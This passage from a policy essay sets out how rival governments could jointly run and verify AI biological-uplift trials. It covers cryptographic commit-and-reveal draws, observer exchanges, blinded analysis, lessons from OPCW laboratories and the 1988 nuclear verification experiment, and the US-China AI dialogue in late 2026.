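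This was a good solution for an American trial, but a rival state could reasonably refuse it because NIST is part of the US government. Outsiders can check that nobody changed a number after NIST published it, but not that it was random to begin with. NIST also standardised a random number generator in 2006 that cryptographers soon suspected of containing a back door for American intelligence. It dropped the generator only in 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened the suspicion.

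An official who could choose the number could bias the result, but only modestly. Suppose an official in the three-country trial with 756 people knows everyone's score on an ability test and tries a million draws to find the one that puts the most able people in the AI arm. The arms would then differ by about 0.35 standard deviations in ability. If each standard deviation doubles a person's odds of success, a useless AI would appear to raise success from 5.9% to 7.4%. This false uplift of 1.5 percentage points is well short of a doubling, but it could push a borderline result over a threshold.

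Institutes can avoid trusting anyone's random numbers by using a standard cryptographic method called commit and reveal. Each institute picks a secret number and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the number. A hash is easy to calculate, but working backwards from it, or finding other data with the same hash, is practically impossible. Once all the hashes are public, the institutes reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes and add them up to determine the draw.

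In a small example, four participants called P, Q, R and S form a block, and two of them will get the AI. There are six possible pairs:

| Remainder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the AI | P, Q | P, R | P, S | Q, R | Q, S | R, S |

Suppose American, British and Chinese institutes each secretly pick a number from 0 to 5. Each adds a long string of random characters to its number before hashing it, because otherwise the others could hash all six numbers and see which one matched. They publish the hashes, then reveal 5, 2 and 4. The total is 11, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 6, so R and S get the AI.

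Now suppose the Americans and British conspired to choose 5 and 2, which add up to 7. Depending on whether the Chinese number is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the remainder will be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 0. If the Chinese institute picked at random, each pair is still equally likely. The same is true for any conspiracy that leaves out at least one institute. Each government knows whether its own number was random, so it doesn't have to trust anybody else's. A real trial would use enormous secret numbers and feed the combined result into a public program that assigned all 189 blocks at once.

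The last institute to reveal its number can still work out the draw before the others do, and might claim a computer failure to avoid a draw it dislikes. The protocol should therefore say that the others will redraw without that institute and publish its refusal. This limits the institute to choosing between two draws instead of a million, which could add less than 0.2 percentage points of false uplift in the example above. The sites must also freeze their participant lists and publish hashes of them before anyone reveals a number. Otherwise a site could reorder the names to suit the draw.

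The partners can use the same method to make other choices that invite suspicion, such as which version of the task to use, which days observers visit and which transcripts to audit.

### Watching, splitting and checking

Even after a fair draw, a site could bias the result by coaching one of the arms. Exchanged observers could deter this, especially if they arrive unannounced. Suppose a site secretly coached participants in four of its 39 sessions. Observers who attended ten sessions chosen at random would have a 71% chance of being present for at least one of the four, and attending twenty would raise that to 95%. They might still miss the coaching, since a supervisor can give a hint in a few words. The exchange should be reciprocal, because a government that lets foreign officials into its laboratory will want the same access in return.

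Physical samples allow a stronger check. The site divides each sample into three parts, measures one, sends another to a partner's laboratory and keeps the third sealed in case the two results disagree. This would work well for DNA, which is easy to ship, but badly for measuring the share of living cells, because cells die on the way. Observers would have to watch that measurement at the site.

When successes are rare, a few samples near the pass mark can reverse the result. In Cambridge, four people with LLMs and five without them completed the core sequence. If a second laboratory had failed two of the five without LLMs, the ratio of the LLM group's success rate to the other group's would have risen from 0.79 to 1.32.

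Two teams answering to different governments could separately write analysis programs from one registered plan. They would receive the data with the arms labelled only X and Y, and compare results before anyone learned which was which. Any difference at that stage would come from a mistake or an ambiguity in the plan, and the teams could fix it without knowing whom the fix helps. Hong and colleagues did something similar with one team, which finished its plan and program before learning the assignments. Each site should also publish a hash of its data every evening. If a record were changed later, the data would no longer match the hash, but this can't catch data that was false when entered.

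Each team could then add one analysis, clearly marked as its own. If both teams reach the same answer by different methods, a third government has less reason to suspect the plan.

### Agreeing beforehand how to disagree

Psychologists sometimes settle disputes through adversarial collaboration, Daniel Kahneman's term for opponents designing a study together and stating in advance what each would conclude from each result. Governments could do the same. Doing so would expose some disagreements that no experiment can settle, such as how much risk is acceptable, before anyone spends money on a trial.

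Suppose the parties to a conditional halt set the threshold at an uplift of 6.6 percentage points, which is a doubling from the Cambridge baseline. In the three-country trial, random variation would put a margin of between three and four points on either side of the estimate (a 90% confidence interval). The result would then fall into one of three ranges:

| Measured uplift | What the trial has shown |
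|---|---|
| Below about 3.3 points | The true uplift is probably under the threshold |
| 3.3 to 10.4 points | It could be on either side |
| Above about 10.4 points | The true uplift is probably over the threshold |

The middle range is wide, and if the true uplift were exactly at the threshold, the result would fall in it about 90% of the time. One government would then correctly say that nobody had proved the danger, and another would correctly say that nobody had proved safety. The agreement therefore has to state what happens after such a result. Training might pause for a fixed period while the sites recruit another group, or continue under extra restrictions. Governments will find this rule much easier to negotiate before they know which of them it will hurt.

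### How chemical weapons inspectors use rival laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has used several of these safeguards for decades. When its inspectors send samples away for analysis, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to test them. The inspected state may keep part of each sample. The designated laboratories belong to governments that distrust one another, including the US, Russia and China.

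Laboratories earn and keep their designation by passing regular proficiency tests. Each receives samples that may contain chemicals relevant to the convention and has 15 days to identify them. One laboratory prepares the samples and another assesses the answers. Reporting a chemical that isn't there counts as a failure, so a laboratory can't pass by naming everything it suspects. One of the designated laboratories belongs to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. The US put the academy on its Entity List in 2021, so a government can evidently treat an institution as a security threat and still belong to a system that accepts its measurements.

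After the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018, designated laboratories confirmed the British identification of the nerve agent. The OPCW published a short summary and gave the full report, with the chemical's name and structure, only to member states. Russia rejected the conclusion, and its foreign minister said a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical. The OPCW replied that this chemical came from a control sample it had included to check the laboratory's work. Russia had used a quality check to dispute the finding. Institutes that use dummy samples in an uplift trial should therefore publish the number and purpose of those samples before the trial starts, along with a hash that commits the institutes to the samples' contents.

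The comparison with an uplift trial is also imperfect. A chemical is either in the sample or not, and another laboratory can check a stored portion years later, but nobody can rerun a novice's first eight weeks in a laboratory. Proficiency tests also depend on somebody knowing the right answer, and nobody knows the true uplift of a new model. The organisers can therefore test only parts of the process this way. For example, they could send every grader some plans of known quality and give both analysis teams invented data containing an uplift that only the organisers know.

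### How the US and the Soviet Union measured each other's bombs

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a closer model for a joint trial, because two rivals measured the same explosions together to settle an argument about how to measure them. The US and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it. American officials said the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit. The US wanted to measure explosions with a cable buried close to the bomb, while the Soviets preferred to use seismic waves recorded far away.

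Part of the dispute arose because seismic waves travel more efficiently through the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than through the rock under Nevada. An explosion of the same size therefore looked bigger in Kazakhstan, and applying the Nevada formula there would overestimate the size of Soviet tests. Uplift trials have a similar problem, since the same AI can produce different results in two countries whose control groups start from different levels.

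The two governments agreed to let each other's scientists measure a nuclear test on their own soil. The US test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet test took place in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Teams from both countries took close-in measurements at both explosions, and both countries recorded the seismic waves. In 1990 they signed a new protocol that allowed both methods and gave each side the right to take close-in measurements of the other's tests if they were planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December.

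The two explosions showed that foreign teams could work at a rival's most secret sites without a disaster for either side, and they gave the negotiators practical experience to write into the protocol. They could not prove how accurate either method was. A first joint uplift trial with a rival could likewise aim only to show that the two sides can work together and to gain experience for the protocol. It might use a harmless task and an openly available model, with both governments measuring at both sites and no policy depending on the outcome.

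The bomb-makers had an easier job in some ways. Both governments had already agreed on the limit, while no government has yet proposed a figure for dangerous uplift. Each side also brought its own instruments and got its own reading within moments. An uplift trial runs for weeks with a single set of participants, and the host could influence their behaviour in ways it could not influence a shock wave. Relations between the two governments were also improving quickly, so the experiment may have been as much a result of growing trust as a cause of it.

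### Who owns the data, and who may publish?

An advisory board had to authorise publication of the Cambridge study, and two of the funders each had a seat on the board. This was reasonable for a study that might contain hazardous details. If governments held those seats and each could veto publication, the public would never know whether a result was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

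A workable agreement could give every partner an identical copy of the anonymous results, with one row per participant showing the site, the arm and the stage reached. Chat logs would stay at the site where participants produced them. The partners would publish success rates for each arm and site on a date fixed before the trial, and no partner could delay publication. Any partner could ask to withhold a detail that might help someone cause harm. A panel with one expert from each country would decide on these requests and publish how many it accepted.

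A government that disagrees with the conclusion should be able to publish a dissent alongside it. The rules could require it to name the step of the protocol it disputes and give its evidence. Once participants have started, it should not be able to withdraw its site's data, except where data law lets individuals withdraw their own. If one of three equal sites dropped out, the trial's power to detect a doubling would fall from about 90% to 80%. More seriously, staff can often see which arm is doing better in their own laboratory, so a government could wait and leave only if it disliked what it saw.

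Canada's industry department, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, distinguishes between three audiences for the results of AI tests: the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and the developers of the system. It recommends as much transparency as possible by default, and lists what evaluators may need to hold back, including hazardous datasets and test questions that might end up in a future model's training data. An uplift trial could apply the distinction as follows:

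| Audience | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Success rates, uncertainty, model version, method in outline, funding, dissents | Marking guide, transcripts, the exact steps where the AI helped most |
| Partner governments | Marking guide, step-by-step results, screened transcript extracts | Participants' identities |
| Developer of the tested model | Dangerous answers its model gave, and how participants got them | Versions of the task reserved for later trials |

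The last restriction needs some enforcement, because if a developer saw all the tasks, its next model could learn them. The model might then help novices more on those tasks than on others, or refuse them while still helping with similar ones. ISED argues that evaluators can substantially reduce this risk only by withholding a large proportion of their test material.

ISED also calls for evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. In a joint trial, governments should disclose theirs too, since a state that gains tax revenue and military advantages from an AI company is not a neutral evaluator of its products. The post names members of the Network as examples of trusted institutions that could receive sensitive results. China is not a member, so the participants in a trial that included a Chinese institute would have to negotiate what that institute could see.

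### Would joint ownership make bad news acceptable?

A government has fewer excuses for rejecting the result if it helped choose the task, supplied part of the random draw and analysed the data itself. This is plausible, but no experiment has tested it on governments, and the historical evidence is mixed.

The nuclear experiment is the best example in favour of joint ownership, though neither government had to accept a finding that went against it. The OPCW is a less encouraging example, because Russia was a member with a designated laboratory and still rejected the organisation's findings. A defender of joint ownership could reply that Russia had no part in the Salisbury investigation. Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain, but Britain suspected a tactic to delay and confuse the inquiry, and the other members voted the proposal down. The case therefore doesn't show what Russia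 would have done with a real share in the work.

Climate science provides a clearer test because governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which gives them unusually strong ownership of a scientific text. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on 1.5 degrees of warming. At the UN climate conference two months later, the US, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report, but they did not claim that anyone had falsified it. They could no longer easily attack the method, so they argued over what the report should oblige them to do.

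Joint ownership may make a trial's result harder to dispute, but it may not make any government act on it. It would still be useful for a conditional halt if the result triggers the halt automatically. If governments have to vote again after seeing the result, those that would lose from a halt can accept the finding and still block the halt.

### Where the US and China stand in late 2026

The US describes the Network partly as an instrument of national policy, with the aim of countering authoritarian influence. NIST has also announced that the American institute will keep advocating for US interests within it. A joint trial with China would probably have to start elsewhere, and the only obvious candidate is the new dialogue between the two governments.

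US and Chinese delegations discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive. At a summit in Washington days later, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News, 2026) gave 27 November as the date of the next. Both men are responsible for economic policy, so a trial would require them to bring in scientists and AI institutes.

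Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article also says both countries worry, among other risks, that AI could help people build biological weapons. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. None of this is a plan for a joint trial, but officials who compare testing methods could reasonably ask how each country measures uplift.

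Trump and Xi were still far apart on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that their disputes over AI chips and export controls also persisted. Trump sounded more flexible afterwards. *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026), quotes Trump as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. A conditional halt could destroy that much value.

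Bessent also announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. An uplift trial could not rely on an unwritten agreement like this, because its safeguards consist almost entirely of written details.

Outside experts expect little more for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, but that dialogue could still build confidence. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China, suggested that technical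 staff for the incident channel could work through existing AI safety institutions. That would put the two countries' scientists in regular contact, which the nuclear experiment also needed before either side could lower a cable into the other's test shaft.

### Is consensus too slow?

One objection to a jointly owned trial is that by the time it produced a result everybody accepted, people would have stopped using the model it tested. AI companies release leading models every few months, and governments can take longer than that to agree on an agenda. The treaty on nuclear tests took 16 years to enter into force.

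The nuclear case also suggests an answer. Most of the delay came before the governments had decided to measure anything together, and the experiment took place within about nine months of the decision to hold it. With a standing trial, governments would negotiate only once. Luca Righetti of METR has suggested a continuous trial, which could run under a protocol signed by several governments. Any model above an agreed level of ability would enter automatically, with the task, analysis and publication date settled in advance.

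The rule for what happens when governments don't agree matters more than the trial's schedule. One government can stop the trial by doing nothing if every round needs unanimous approval, but not if the trial continues unless all members agree to change it. Amendments would apply only from the following year, so nobody could change the rules for a model already under test.

A standing trial would detect large effects much sooner than small ones. If the sites together recruited 70 new participants a month, one month's intake would be enough to detect a fivefold uplift from the Cambridge baseline with 90% power, and the result could arrive about three months after recruitment began. Detecting a doubling would take ten months' intake, by which time companies might have released several newer models.

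Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the trial tested ten models that gave no uplift, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 40%. The governments could require a second group of 70 to confirm any alarm before a halt took effect. This would cut the chance of a false halt across the ten models to about 2.5%, and the trial would still catch a real fivefold uplift about 81% of the time. The second group would add about a month if the sites recruited it while the first group worked.

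A standing trial still can't make a government hand over a model. The US could forbid its companies to supply one, as the order of June 2026 showed, and China could do the same under its draft export rules. The protocol could require the parties to treat a withheld model as if it had exceeded the threshold until a trial shows otherwise. Governments with leading AI companies would resist that clause more than any other, but without it they could avoid an unwelcome finding by withholding the model.
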